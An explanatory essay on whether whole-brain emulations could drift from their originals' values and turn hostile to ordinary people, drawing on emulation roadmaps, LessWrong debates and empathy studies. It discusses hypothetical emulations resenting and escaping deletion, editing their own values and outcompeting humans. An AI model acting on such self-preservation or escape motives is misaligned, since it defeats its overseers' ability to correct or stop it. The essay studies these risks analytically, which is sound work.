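# Could whole-brain emulations drift far enough from human character to become hostile to ordinary people?

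## What an emulation is, and what it would mean for one to turn hostile

A whole-brain emulation is a computer program that reproduces the workings of a particular person's brain closely enough to behave as that person would. Novelists and many researchers call making one "uploading". The idea draws on the work of neuroscientists, who already model neurons and small circuits in software, and of philosophers and economists, who have asked since at least the 1990s what such minds would do. No human emulation exists. A human brain has around 86 billion neurons, and fully mapping their connections is far beyond present technical and economic means, according to the University of Warwick's *How close are we to building a digital copy of the human brain?*

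An emulation would start out with the memories, habits and loyalties of its original, the biological person whose brain supplied the data. Writers disagree about whether it would still care about ordinary people (unenhanced biological humans) once it lived as software, partly because they use one word for several things.

### From brain to program

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), the standard technical account, is a roadmap that grew out of a May 2007 workshop at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. It divides the work of emulating a brain into three steps.

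The first is scanning. Technicians would preserve a brain chemically, cut it into pieces small enough for a microscope, and image every piece. Most participants in the workshop thought the images would have to resolve details of about 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres, since the thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres across. Sandberg and Bostrom consider scanning a living brain much harder than slicing a dead one. If they are right, nobody could compare the emulation with the living person it was copied from.

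In the next step, translation, image-processing software would correct distortions, trace each cell from slice to slice, find the synapses (the junctions where one neuron passes a signal to another) and estimate from their appearance how they act. This would produce an inventory of the brain's parts, which could be combined with a mathematical model of neural activity to make a simulation that a computer can run.

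The last step is running the model. This takes memory, processing power and a body, because a brain's activity depends on signals from the senses and on muscles that respond to its commands. The body could be a robot or a simulated body in a virtual environment.

An emulation reproduces a brain's internal workings as well as its behaviour. Sandberg and Bostrom describe a brain by its state x(t) at time t. The next state follows the rule x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), where I is the input from the senses, and behaviour is an output that depends on the state, O(t) = g(x(t)). A program simulates the brain if it gives the same outputs for the same inputs, within some tolerance. To emulate the brain, its internal rule must also be f, allowing for a relabelling of the states. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, illustrate the difference with a language model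 trained on somebody's diary. The model can reproduce the diarist's style and opinions convincingly, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, it will most likely make something up. An emulation would have the memory or report that it had none. Similarly, a program that has learned how a kind person writes may not act kindly in a situation the diary doesn't cover.

Even a true emulation would not behave exactly as its original would, because brains are noisy and probably chaotic, which makes tiny differences grow. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore require only that the emulation stay within the range of what the original might have done under the same noise, so one startling act is weak evidence of a bad copy. Fidelity is how exactly an emulation reproduces the features of the brain that shape behaviour, and it comes in degrees. At one of the roadmap's levels of success,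 a program could show the full range of human behaviour and learning without emulating any particular person. The next level requires its activity to resemble that of the original brain more than that of any other.

The roadmap also rests on the hypothesis that builders could emulate a brain without understanding it as a whole. They would need to know the parts and the local rules by which the parts affect one another, and have enough theory to tell which data matter and to test the result. This bears on safety because, if the hypothesis is correct, a laboratory could run a person's mind without anyone knowing which of its millions of details make that person care about strangers.

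### What software allows and biology does not

Sotala (2012) points out in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* that a human worker takes nine months to gestate and then two or three decades to become productive. Copying a digital mind takes only as long as copying a file, provided there is hardware to run the copy. The copy starts with the original's skills and any grudges the original held.

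An operator could also save an emulation's state and later start any number of identical copies from it. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, describes how an employer might use this to avoid the fatigue, boredom and distraction that make human productivity vary. The employer would save the emulation at its most productive moment, start a copy from that state for each short task, and delete the copy when the task is done, freeing the computing power for the next one. This would mean deleting enormous numbers of short-lived minds, but Shulman thinks it could multiply output severalfold on any job that takes less than about an hour.

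An emulation that runs faster than a human brain experiences more time than passes on the clock, and the time it experiences is its subjective time. Sotala notes that even a 10% speed advantage gives a mind more than an extra month every year. If staff start an emulation at 1,000 times human speed on Friday evening and come back 48 hours later, it has lived for about five and a half years. A person who pauses for ten seconds before answering it would make it wait nearly three hours. Nobody knows what speeds the hardware would permit, but most arguments about long lives and isolation assume speedups on roughly this scale.

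Finally, software can be edited. Shulman imagines changes to the program that mimic drugs, neurosurgery or altered genes, which experimenters could test on thousands or millions of copies. He expects most such changes to leave the emulation impaired or mentally ill and a few to make it more productive. Augmentation means changing an emulation so that it becomes more capable than its original. It doesn't include copying the emulation or running it faster, since those leave the mind itself unchanged.

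### Four routes to hostility, and two cases without drift

Value drift is change over time in what a mind cares about, whether or not the mind approves of the change. It is the usual explanation of how a decent person's emulation might become dangerous, but the term covers several processes that have little in common. Suppose the person emulated is a hospital nurse who is patient with difficult people and fond of most of them.

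Her emulation might be a faulty copy. Mandelbaum (2022), in *Everything and More*, asks whether a wiring diagram of the brain would be enough to reproduce someone's personality and character, and urges scepticism, partly because the brain's chemistry may matter as well as its connections. A scan that missed something important could produce a program with the nurse's memories and professional manner but without her concern for patients. Strictly speaking, this would not be drift, because the difference would be present when the program first ran.

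An accurate copy might also change through experience. The emulated nurse might lose touch with the people she knew, form attachments to other emulations, and after some subjective centuries lose interest in ordinary people. *Whole brain emulation*, a profile by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, says that an emulation would probably start with motives like those of the original brain, but that these might not last in a "weird, alien digital environment". Shulman describes a way to avoid this, in which copies agree to be deleted after a limited time, before they can diverge.

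A third route is deliberate modification by an employer, a government or the emulation itself. Sotala gives the example of an emulation that grieves over the deaths of its friends and edits itself to believe that they are still alive. Afterwards it may not want to undo the edit. The definition of value drift therefore does not depend on whether the emulation approves of the change, because a mind can be content with a change that its earlier self would have dreaded. For the same reason, asking an emulation whether it is content would not show whether its values had drifted.

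Selection among many copies is stranger, because it can change a population's values without changing any individual's. Suppose there are two variants of the nurse, one slightly more willing than the other to do profitable work that hurts somebody. If the more willing variant gains 10% on the other in each round of copying, after fifty rounds its numbers relative to the other's will have grown more than a hundredfold. In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), the economist Robin Hanson raised the prospect that cheap replication could once again make the evolution of human values a powerful force in history. Shulman warns that the outcome might be a population with "quite inhuman values".

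The distinction between these routes matters because a remedy for one can be useless against another. Better microscopes would reduce the number of faulty copies but would not affect selection. A ban on editing would not stop experience from changing an emulation. Returning an emulation to its saved state every week would stop it from changing, but would also preserve any faults it started with.

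That last possibility leads to a case that involves no drift, because some people are already dangerous. 80,000 Hours observes that humans can be "untrustworthy, selfish, and cruel", and an accurate emulation of such a person would share those traits, think faster, and run in as many copies as the hardware allowed. The danger here comes from the copy's accuracy, so a less accurate copy would be more likely to be harmless.

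An emulation could also turn hostile because of a grievance. Suppose the same nurse, copied perfectly and never edited, is put in the arrangement that Shulman describes. She starts up, learns that she will be deleted after forty minutes of work, and knows that thousands of her copies have already been deleted the same way. Shulman remarks that self-concerned individuals would prefer to escape. She could see the people who run her as enemies without any change of character, as most people in her position would. Whether she truly suffers is a separate question. Anders Sandberg, co-author of the roadmap, told Gizmodo that it may be best to assume that an emulated system could have the same mental processes as the thing it copies. The answer makes little difference to the risk to ordinary people, since an accurate emulation would act on the grievance either way.

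Emulation could also be dangerous without any emulation being hostile. In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) tie the risk mainly to computer security and the order in which the enabling research arrives. They argue that if thieves can easily take over other people's processing time, the technology could destabilise world politics whatever the emulations are like. The same security weaknesses would also affect how much harm a hostile emulation could do.

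### Three senses of "human-like"

People who trust emulations more than other artificial minds often say they do so because an emulation would be "human-like", which can mean at least three things.

"Human" can mean *made like a human*. An emulation built by scanning a brain is human in this sense by definition, and remains largely so even if it runs at 1,000 times human speed and leads a life no human has led. The word can also mean *behaving as humans do*. A language model trained on a diary does so, at least on the subjects the diary covers, though nobody built it like a brain. Finally, it can mean *humane*, which is giving weight to the suffering of others and being willing to give something up to prevent it. An emulation augmented until no psychologist could understand its thinking would still be humane if it sacrificed something it valued to spare a stranger pain.

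An argument for safety has to get from the first sense to the third, and it usually goes through the second. It holds that an emulation has the structure of a human brain, so it will behave as humans do, and will therefore be humane. Even if the first inference is sound, the second fails, because human behaviour includes torture, bullying and massacre as well as nursing. Sandberg and Bostrom mention, as a limiting case of success, a personalised Turing test, in which outsiders who know the person cannot tell whether the answers come from him or from the emulation. If the original had been a camp guard who enjoyed his work, his emulation would pass that test by being cruel, and gentleness would suggest an error in the scan.

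So knowing whether an emulation is still human-like does not settle whether it is safe. A more convincing argument would combine a claim about the particular person who was copied with some reason to think that person's good qualities would survive the emulation's circumstances. Human decency may well depend on things outside the brain, such as neighbours, the police and the need for other people's help, though the two sides dispute how much.

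### Indifference and cruelty

A hostile emulation could harm people out of indifference, because it gives their interests no weight, or out of cruelty, because it wants them to suffer.

Most of the literature describes indifference, even where it uses more dramatic language. Sotala sees the crucial risk as the creation of minds whose goals differ greatly from humanity's and who end up with more power to achieve them, which doesn't require malice. He quotes a forecast of Hanson's in which billions of digital minds crowd into the volume of a present-day skyscraper and pay rents so high that most humans could not live there. Humans could be forced out of such a city without anyone wishing them harm, simply because those who could have made room for them saw no reason to.

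The difference between an indifferent emulation and a cruel one matters a great deal to their victims. An indifferent emulation has no use for anyone's pain. Its victims could improve their chances by staying out of its way or needing few resources, and if it cared about them even faintly, it might spare them when doing so took almost no resources. These defences fail against a cruel emulation, because it wants its victims to suffer and would spend resources to keep them alive. They could not count on outliving it either. 80,000 Hours points out that digital people, unlike human tyrants, would not grow old and die. Shulman describes how copies from one saved state could staff a police force with an officer for every resident, each replaced before his opinions had time to shift. He notes that the same method could uphold a liberal constitution.

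Indifference could still do more harm than cruelty, because an indifferent emulation could kill everybody, while a cruel one might hurt only a few people. Revenge is harder to classify. An emulation that wants its former owners to suffer is cruel by the definition above, but redress might end its hostility, which is not true of someone who simply enjoys hurting people.

### Where the views part

The most hopeful view is that whatever makes a person care about others lies in the brain, that an accurate scan would capture it, and that it would last. Each of these claims is disputed. Some doubt that an imperfect copy would keep concern for others along with memory and skill, since one could be lost without the others. Others accept that a scan could copy this concern but doubt that it would last. Psychologists have followed adult character over decades, in people who have bodies and live among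 others, while an emulation might live for millennia without a body or other people around it. It is also unclear whether an emulation could become far more intelligent and keep its values.

Other writers think that emulations could become hostile without any profound change in character. Some expect ordinary vanity, resentment and partiality to do the damage once emulations have enough power. Others think the character of any single emulation hardly matters, because competition would determine which ones multiplied. Still others would first ask how humans had treated the emulations before any emulation turned on anyone.

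## The view that a faithful copy keeps its original's concern for others

People who expect emulations to stay kind usually argue that accurate copying changes very little. If a woman gives a tenth of her income to famine relief, something in her brain makes her do it. A program that reproduces the workings of her brain should reproduce that too, and it is hard to see why different hardware would make it stop caring whether people starve.

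The computer engineer Wei Dai defended this view in 2013 on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence. In a thread for newcomers' introductions, *Welcome to Less Wrong (5th thread, March 2013)*, one participant had claimed that people who became emulations would have lost their humanity by definition. Dai answered that, if the copy was accurate, he would still want roughly what he already wanted, and that somebody who was altruistic towards humanity beforehand should probably remain so.

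A second participant objected to the word "should", since the issue was whether the person *would* remain altruistic. Even altruism that a person endorses might depend on the brain's capacity for empathy, which could break down in a mind that no longer related to other humans. The participant cited the narrator of Ted Chiang's story "Understand", who becomes superhumanly intelligent, and Dr Manhattan in the comic *Watchmen*, who gains godlike powers and loses interest in people. Another participant dismissed both examples as generalising from fictional evidence. *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* is an essay about this error, and its examples include people who respond to any mention of advanced AI by bringing up the *Terminator* films. The objector accepted that a story can suggest a possibility but can't show how likely it is. The two stories are also poor comparisons,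 because both characters gain enormous powers, which an accurate emulation need not do.

### The first minute

The participant who rejected the stories argued that an accurate emulation of an altruist would still be altruistic during its first minute awake, because its surroundings could change it only if the same experiences would have changed the original.

The deduction can be written in the notation of Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap, where f takes a brain's state x(t) and its input I to the next state, and g gives its behaviour. If y(t) is the emulation's state and the copy is accurate, then y(0) = x(0), and the same f and g govern both. If both receive the same input, the emulation's next state is f(I, y(0)), which equals f(I, x(0)), the original's next state. The same step applies at every later moment, so the two go on behaving alike, apart from the effects of noise.

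An emulation can therefore behave differently from its original only if its starting state, its input or the rule that updates its state differs. The equations don't include the material it runs on, so replacing neurons with silicon could not by itself make an altruist callous.

The deduction also covers the shock an emulation might feel on learning, in its first minute, that its biological body is dead and that it is now a program. That news is an input like any other, so if it made the emulation callous, it would have done the same to the original, had someone convinced her that she was a program. Experimenters could in principle test this before a scan by using a very good virtual-reality headset to deceive a volunteer into believing she had been emulated.

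The deduction holds for the thousandth year as well as the first minute, but it shows only that the emulation will do whatever its original would have done after the same experiences. People have a fair idea of how a kind person behaves after one strange minute, but nobody knows how she would behave after a thousand years as software, because no human being has lived that long or in those conditions. The second participant accepted the first-minute argument and replied that value drift would have taken over by the 999,999th minute, which is consistent with the deduction. The deduction does change which evidence matters, because it turns a worry about machines into a question about how people change, which psychologists have at least studied.

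The argument gives no protection once somebody edits the program, because an edit replaces the rule f with a different one. The participant who made the argument conceded that after code modification "some but not all bets are off". Another participant expected to keep preferring that people not suffer if only their own material changed, but to hold radically different values within hours if their intelligence doubled. A sceptic replied that most emulations, if not all, would end up augmented. If so, the argument would apply to very few of them for very long, though how many would depend on who controlled the editing.

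### Which concerns would carry over

Copying a person's concern for others does not guarantee that the copy will still act on it in new surroundings. Philosophers distinguish terminal values, which a person holds for their own sake, from instrumental ones, which serve some other end. One participant in the 2013 exchange had loved a set of alphabet blocks as a small child but now ignored them, having learned to picture all their interesting arrangements without touching them. The blocks had been a means to something else, and someone's kindness could be too. If a man helps his neighbours because he may need their help, his emulation might stop helping anyone once it needed nothing from them, even if the scan was accurate and what he ultimately wanted had not changed.

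Another participant answered that they valued humanity for its own sake, and also the existence of happy, thinking beings generally. The participant with the blocks asked how anyone could know this about themselves. The question is fair because a kind person who has always depended on the people around her has never had to find out whether she would care about them if she didn't need them. An accurate emulation would have her actual motives, but would know no more about them than she did.

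The sceptic also asked the others whether anyone would still feel altruistic if the whole world were a party that nobody could leave, with guests so dull that their conversation was predictable word for word. One reply was that boring people's suffering would still matter. Many people do seem to care in this way. The hospital nurse of the earlier examples may find half her patients tedious and still get up at night when they are in pain. This suggests checking how candidates for scanning treat people who are neither useful nor entertaining. Good conduct towards such people would be better evidence of terminal concern than warmth towards friends.

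Some values refer to the person who holds them. A mathematician may want a problem solved, or may want to be the one who solves it. After copying, both minds share the first wish and can cooperate on it. If the wish is to be the solver, each mind wants that for itself. Likewise, a perfect copy would want its original's house, job or marriage as much as the original does. A wish that strangers not starve doesn't refer to the person who holds it, so altruism should survive copying with less trouble than self-interest does. The copy would still be self-interested, though. According to *3. Uploading*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, a high-fidelity copy would have all of a human's desires and drives, and would be upset at being made a second-class citizen.

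### The comparison with designed AI

Dai claimed that an altruist's emulation would probably remain altruistic. A more modest claim is that emulations would be safer than artificial minds that engineers design from scratch. The philosopher Nick Bostrom discusses arguments for and against this in *Superintelligence* (2014), and 80,000 Hours adapts them in its profile of whole-brain emulation.

The most relevant of these reasons is that an emulation would probably start with its original's motives, whereas with many possible kinds of advanced AI it is unclear whether the system would have goals at all, or which ones. The comparison favours emulation if the inherited motives are a better bet than unknown ones, even if they are not admirable. The 80,000 Hours caveats about digital surroundings and cruel originals still apply, and the first-minute argument also leaves the question of digital surroundings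 open.

Emulations might also be easier to understand, because people have a lot of experience understanding one another and could use it to foresee and prevent unintended behaviour. This would have to be everyday understanding, since a laboratory might run a brain without knowing how it works. A supervisor could notice that an emulated colleague had become evasive or resentful, as she would with anyone else. That skill would become less reliable as the colleague's life grew stranger. An emulation that had spent a subjective century among its own copies, for example, might show resentment in ways that no supervisor had seen before.

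Another advantage is that researchers would very probably emulate simple animals, such as the roundworm *C. elegans*, before they could emulate a human, which would give society time to prepare laws and security measures. However, emulating a roundworm would reveal little about whether concern for others survives copying, because roundworms have no such concern.

Pursuing emulation also carries risks. Data from brain scans might teach researchers enough neuroscience to build neuromorphic AI, which borrows from the brain's design without copying any particular person. Bostrom considers it less safe than other forms of AI, and it would not inherit an altruist's character. Emulations might also prove less intelligent than other kinds of AI. Developers could then build those as well, and humanity would have to get through two dangerous transitions. 80,000 Hours concludes that work on emulation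 could be extremely valuable if one is pessimistic about other AI, provided that the work makes emulation substantially more likely to arrive first. That condition looks hard to meet, because designed systems are already in wide use and no human emulation exists.

### Would an emulation look after its original?

In 2025 an AI safety researcher posting on LessWrong took the hopeful view further and based a plan for AI alignment on emulation. Alignment means getting a powerful system to pursue the aims of the people it is supposed to serve. An accurate, faster emulation of someone who gets on well with herself would share her aims and be more capable than she is. The researcher suggests that emulation may be essentially the only way to get such a mind.

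Two of the researcher's definitions concern whether being an emulation is enough for alignment with the original. "Weak upload sufficiency" is the claim that a typical emulation cares at least a little about its original. "Strong upload sufficiency" is the claim that the two can be almost perfectly aligned, even to the point where the emulation acts purely as the original's agent and gives its own welfare no special weight. Two other definitions concern whether alignment requires an emulation. "Weak upload necessity" is the claim that it is very difficult in practice to build a smarter system aligned with a typical person unless an emulation of that person is at its core. "Strong upload necessity" is the claim that only an emulation could be a perfectly aligned successor.

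The necessity claims rest on the idea that a person's values may be about as complex as her whole mind, so the only way to work out exactly what she would want is to run the mind. Suppose engineers build a system that learns a person's wishes by watching her. It could ignore how she bends her wrist when she flosses, but to predict her preferences across every task it might face, it would need an ever more detailed model of her. According to weak necessity, if such a system succeeded, it would probably be because the model had become an emulation. This is a conjecture, and the researcher knows of no airtight mathematical argument for or against it. Even if true, it would show only that the alternatives to emulation are bad.

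Sufficiency matters more for the safety of ordinary people. To illustrate the weak form, the researcher imagines a comfortable, secure emulation of a psychologically normal person gaining unrivalled power. It would protect its original from danger, try to improve her life, and not let anyone take her apart for raw materials. If a later, self-improved version of it harmed her, that would be a failure the emulation had not intended. The researcher is confident of this, except for emulations that someone has tortured or has run 10,000 times faster than everything around them until they went insane. The researcher thinks the strong form holds approximately for some people and not for others.

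Both forms concern an emulation's feelings about one person, and it takes a large further assumption to conclude that it would care about everyone else. The researcher expects that an emulation would still want to protect the original's family and friends and save the world from catastrophe, which would follow if the original wanted those things. But a person can be devoted to herself and ten others and care very little about the rest. If only the rich could afford emulations, each might faithfully protect its original while billions of people had no emulation to protect them. The researcher's plan partly addresses this by emulating more than ten people once the technology is well tested, and eventually perhaps everybody, though who was emulated first would still matter a great deal.

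The plan also depends on the copy being a real one, because neither form of sufficiency applies to a program that merely imitates somebody well. The researcher proposes training a neural network from scratch to imitate a person's actions, with the help of recordings from her brain, instead of waiting for brain scanning. The recordings would be increasingly out of date as training went on, so the network would have to predict her choices instead of reading them from the recordings. Fine-tuning an existing language model would be unlikely to produce an emulation that behaved properly in new situations.

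### Affection for past selves

One commenter doubted that even a real copy would stay loyal, because the commenter's own values had changed in ten years and a copy running much faster would diverge much sooner.

The researcher answered that people usually endorse how their values change, so the change may not be a bad thing, and that people seldom come to hate their past selves. The researcher felt protective and affectionate towards the self of ten or fifteen years earlier, and found it hard to imagine wanting to kill him or letting somebody else do it. If an emulation regards its original as a kind of past self, weak sufficiency should still hold after a good deal of drift.

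The commenter rejected the first answer because later selves judge their changes by the values those changes produced, so they are almost certain to approve. As a rough guess, the commenter attributed 70% of the apparent endorsement to this effect, 20% to people justifying their past decisions, and 10% to cases in which the earlier self, asked in advance, would have agreed that the new values were better. The commenter could also easily imagine changing over hundreds of years into someone their present self would find horrifying.

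This is a good objection to treating endorsement as a sign of safety, but it is weaker against the answer about affection, because nothing guarantees that people will be fond of who they used to be. Some despise their younger selves, but most don't, which is a real, if informal, observation about human beings.

That observation covers only easy cases, though, because nobody's past self is alive and competing with them for the same house, or able to switch them off. An original who survived the scan would be, and she would also change into somebody the emulation had never been. The researcher suspects that without deliberate countermeasures an emulation would drift away from its original, and that strong sufficiency would usually decay into the weak kind or "perhaps even worse".

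Affection for a past self also does little to preserve concern for the people that self cared about. A woman of fifty may be fond of who she was at thirty-five, yet not have called any of her friends from those years in a decade. Her emulation could be just as fond of her, and keep her safe and comfortable, long after it had lost interest in the strangers she used to send money to.

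## The view that an emulation would stop being one of us

The critic whom Wei Dai answered in 2013 thought that an emulation would have lost its humanity, partly because of what the word "human" means and partly because the emulation would have no body. Other doubters in the same exchange suspected that kindness depends on being able to relate to other people, and that an emulation would gradually lose that ability.

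### Simulated wood

The critic argued that sharing a person's experiences doesn't make something the same type of thing as that person. A programmer could simulate a piece of wood down to its molecular structure and burn it in a simulated fire, and there would still be no wood. Likewise, a program that simulates a person is not a human being, however good the simulation.

Shores (2011), in *Misbehaving Machines*, describes a related dispute about what makes someone the same person, using the roboticist Hans Moravec's terms. On the body-identity position, a person lasts only as long as their body's material does. Moravec preferred pattern identity, which locates the person in "the pattern and the process going on in my head and body", and he pointed out that the body replaces its atoms during life. Someone who agrees can say that an accurate emulation is still the person it came from, and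 so presumably still human. Each side's conclusion therefore depends on the definition it chooses.

One participant replied that software is never human under some definitions, but that those definitions are of little use for thinking about how emulations would behave. Even if an emulation's hunger is only simulated, one can still ask whether it would lead to a simulated desire for food, and whether reliably simulating everything else in a person would lead to simulated versions of the person's other wants. The critic conceded that exact simulations, with all the typical human limitations, probably would have the same wants as real humans, which matters more for safety than whether they meet a definition of human.

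The comparison with wood also fails when the question is safety. A simulated plank can't hold up a real roof, because its strength has no effect outside the computer, but a simulated accountant does real sums and, if the program has access to a bank, can make real payments. It could therefore steal real money even if its greed were only simulated.

Optimists sometimes rely on a definition too. In *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), a survey of people who work on preserving bodies or brains in the hope of reviving them later, one respondent remarked that a faithful emulation of somebody enthusiastic about being emulated would go on expressing enthusiasm "by definition of faithful emulation". That is true, and would be equally true of kindness, but it only explains what "faithful" means. It doesn't help determine whether a laboratory has made a faithful emulation,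 or how long the enthusiasm would last once the emulation had experienced some of its new life.

The critic then imagined that we make simulated versions of everyone, put them in cyberspace, and kill all the biological people. Would it matter that some source code somewhere still wanted what they had wanted? The critic felt that humanity would have been destroyed. One participant replied that it would matter a great deal, provided the code was running, and that some things would be lost and others would survive, as when an 18-year-old grows to be 80. Another said that the flesh and bone would be gone, but some of the values, opinions, thoughts and dreams would remain. Someone else said that backing up the victims would not make the murders less heinous. The critic concluded that losing any part of humanity is unacceptable.

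Many people would share the critic's horror, but the story gives them no reason to fear emulations, who do none of the killing in it. If the emulations wanted what their originals wanted, the killing would appall them, since the dead would include those originals and their families. The thought experiment is a good objection to replacing ordinary people with copies, but it has no bearing on how copies would treat people who were still alive.

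The definition could affect how emulations behave if they came to believe it. The critic suggested that a mind free of human weaknesses might lose all allegiance to humanity because it was no longer part of it. Another participant didn't expect emulations to lose that allegiance merely by discovering that they no longer counted as human, but could imagine a self-serving doctrine of emulation supremacy developing in the long run. This is a reasonable worry, since people have often treated outsiders badly after deciding that those outsiders were a different kind of being. But the effect would depend on which group emulations felt they belonged to, and they could be wrong about that under any definition.

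### Hunger, fatigue and mortality

The critic's argument from the body is a prediction about behaviour and doesn't depend on the definition. An emulation might include a body and surroundings as well as a mind, but the critic expected that most would include only a mind and so wouldn't feel hunger, thirst or tiredness. The critic argued that such needs mostly define people, citing Maslow's pyramid, a psychological theory that treats needs like food and safety as the most basic. The critic reported spending only a few hours a day thinking and the rest on sleep, food, drink, sex and exercise, with goals dominated by getting the resources to support a family. On this view, a mind with none of these needs would be a new type of agent that wanted other things.

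This points to a real gap in the first-minute argument, which guarantees the same behaviour only if the emulation receives the same input its original would have. Part of a brain's input comes from the gut, the heart and the glands. Without them, an emulation's input would be different from the first moment, even if the scan was perfect.

One participant doubted that bodily needs matter so much to what people want. This participant spent perhaps a couple of hours a day on them, but they played little part in the participant's long-term plans or self-image. Most adults with secure incomes don't organise their lives around avoiding starvation, and we treat being dominated by such fears as abnormal and pay for therapy. An emulation that paid for computing time instead of rent might still want much the same things in the long term. Some people can't eat or excrete normally because of a medical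 condition, and nobody sensible thinks them less human for it.

These examples show that a person can lose one bodily function and keep the same character, but not what would happen to somebody who lost every bodily function at once. A patient with a feeding tube still gets tired, feels pain and expects to die.

A simpler reply is that builders could simulate the needs. If certain experiences make people human, and we care about emulations being human, we should design emulations to have those experiences. *Digital people would be an even bigger deal* starts with such a case, a simulation of you that reacts to "virtual hunger" and "virtual weather" just as you would.

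Philosophers who study embodiment give this reply some support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embodied Cognition* discusses specific ways in which thinking depends on the physical body. The strongest form of this idea rules out emulating a mind. *Mind-upload. The ultimate challenge to the embodied mind theory* (2017) concludes that one can't consistently believe both that a mind could move to a digital device and that a mind needs a body to exist. If a mind does need a body, a program copied from a brain would have no mind. But this, like the question of whether an emulation truly suffers, makes little difference to the risk if the program still acts as the person would.

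In *Brain in a Vat or Body in a World?*, Thompson and Cosmelli (2011) reconsider the thought experiment about a brain kept alive in a tank. They assume by default that any tank able to keep the brain working properly would have to do so much that it would amount to a surrogate body. Cosmelli and Thompson (2012) define a body as a self-regulating system with its own internal processes that can sense and act on the outside world. Their subject is consciousness, which they think requires a living body, and a simulated body may not count as living. Still, if a working brain needs something that does a body's job, the bodiless emulation that critics usually describe may be impossible. Any emulation that ran properly would then have a substitute body, and with it at least some bodily needs.

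*Is artificial consciousness achievable?* (2024) argues that in living things, the ability to tell good from bad is tied to having a body and works through emotions, reward systems and preferences. A system with no preferences could not learn or remember. So an emulation stripped of all bodily feeling would probably fail to function rather than become a cold, efficient schemer.

The worrying cases are therefore emulations with partial or altered bodies. Zanichelli and colleagues say that an emulation must receive signals standing in for hormones and other body-wide chemicals as well as for light and sound, but they leave open whether builders would have to model the whole body. Even builders who could simulate hunger might leave it out, since an employer has little reason to pay for a worker's appetite and the worker might be glad to lose it. *Technology will destroy human nature* argues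 that as technology loosens the limits on our bodies and minds, we will be increasingly tempted to drop whatever those limits had made necessary, until the result is no longer "even remotely human".

Scarcity and death are harder to simulate than hunger. An emulation could feel hungry but still have unlimited virtual food, so it would live more like a rich person than a poor one. If it knew that its state had been saved the night before, it would expect to lose only a day's memories in a fall from a virtual cliff. An article from USC Dornsife, the University of Southern California's college of letters, arts and sciences, suggests why this might matter. It compares present-day AI systems to human sociopaths, but says they lack even the restraints sociopaths have, because neither personal pain nor a fear of death inhibits them. An emulation would inherit its original's fears, but it might learn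 that some of them were no longer very relevant to its life.

But needs and fears also cause much harm, as when hungry people steal or frightened people shoot. An emulation that could not starve would lose one of the oldest motives for taking things from others, along with one of the reasons for treating them carefully. The argument from the body gives good grounds to expect that an emulation would want different things if its bodily life changed a lot, but we can't tell from it whether those changes would make the emulation more dangerous.

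### Empathy in people who cannot feel pain

Some people are born unable to feel physical pain, and researchers have studied how they respond to other people's pain. If caring about another person's pain required having felt pain oneself, they should be indifferent to it.

*Is pain the price of empathy?* (2006) compared patients born unable to feel pain with people who feel it normally. The two groups gave similar ratings to painful situations described in words, and were similarly likely to see pain in facial expressions. But when they watched video clips of painful events without seeing or hearing the victim's reaction, the patients gave lower and more varied pain ratings and felt less distress. Patients with more emotional empathy judged others to be in more pain, but the comparison group showed no such link.

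The neurologist Nicolas Danziger and his colleagues then scanned such patients' brains while showing them a finger caught in shears and a face screwed up in pain. According to Science News' *I feel your pain, even though I can't feel mine*, they expected activity in two regions associated with pain to differ greatly from other people's, but found it was similar. The patients did differ in regions along the middle of the brain involved in taking an emotional perspective. These regions were highly active only in patients who scored high on empathy, while in other people their activity had little to do with empathy. Danziger said the patients' empathy is "far from automatic". People born without a limb seem to do something similar. According to *Pain suffering and the self. An active allostatic inference explanation*, they are distressed by the sight of pain in the body part they lack, but understand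 it by inference.

An emulation that could not feel pain might therefore still care about people who could, at least if its original was an empathetic person. But the patients underestimated pain in the silent clips, and an emulation that managed a water supply or a company's accounts might work under similar conditions, never seeing or hearing the people it hurt.

The comparison is imperfect because these patients had never felt pain, whereas an emulation would remember decades of it. People who lose sensation as adults are a closer match. Guadagni, Sarà and colleagues (2019), in *Cognitive and Emotional Empathy in Individuals with Spinal Cord Injury*, compared 20 patients with 20 matched controls, expecting the patients to show less empathy. The two groups' emotional responses to pictures of people did not differ significantly, and the patients scored higher on a questionnaire about seeing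 things from other people's point of view (24.6 against 21.2). Patients injured longer ago did respond less strongly to some pictures, but the reported correlations are for pleasant and neutral scenes, so they are poor evidence that concern for people in distress fades.

Galli, Sebastianelli and colleagues (2025), in *Chronic Pain Modulates Empathic Responses in People with Spinal Cord Injury*, found the opposite in 15 patients and 15 controls. The patients scored 16.4 on the same perspective-taking scale, against 20.6 for the controls, and also reported less concern for others. All the patients had chronic pain, and those who found it more unpleasant tended to report less concern (a correlation of −0.62). Guadagni and colleagues had not accounted for chronic pain. Both groups are small, and a correlation can't establish cause, but the later result suggests that a mind in constant discomfort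 may be a bigger worry than one that feels too little.

Experiments that briefly dull healthy people's pain have also had conflicting results. In *Placebo Analgesia Does Not Reduce Empathy for Naturalistic Depictions of Others’ Pain*, researchers put a placebo gel on one hand of 45 volunteers. It reduced the pain they felt in that hand but not their empathy for pain in other people's hands. *Hypnotic analgesia reduces brain responses to pain seen in others* reports that relieving people's pain through hypnosis also weakened their brain responses to other people's pain. These studies measured ratings, questionnaires and brain activity, but none tested whether people who felt less would help others less or harm them more. All the subjects also still had bodies and lived among other people.

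### The 999,999th minute

The participant who thought kindness might depend on relating to others expected drift to have overcome an emulation's original values by the 999,999th minute. That is a little under two years of subjective time, or about 17 hours of real time at 1,000 times human speed, though the participant presumably didn't mean it as a precise forecast. They added that the argument works only if altruism is strongly related to empathy. If they woke as an emulation, their first priority would be to preserve their values, but with a mind made of "evolution's spaghetti code", those values might drift before they succeeded.

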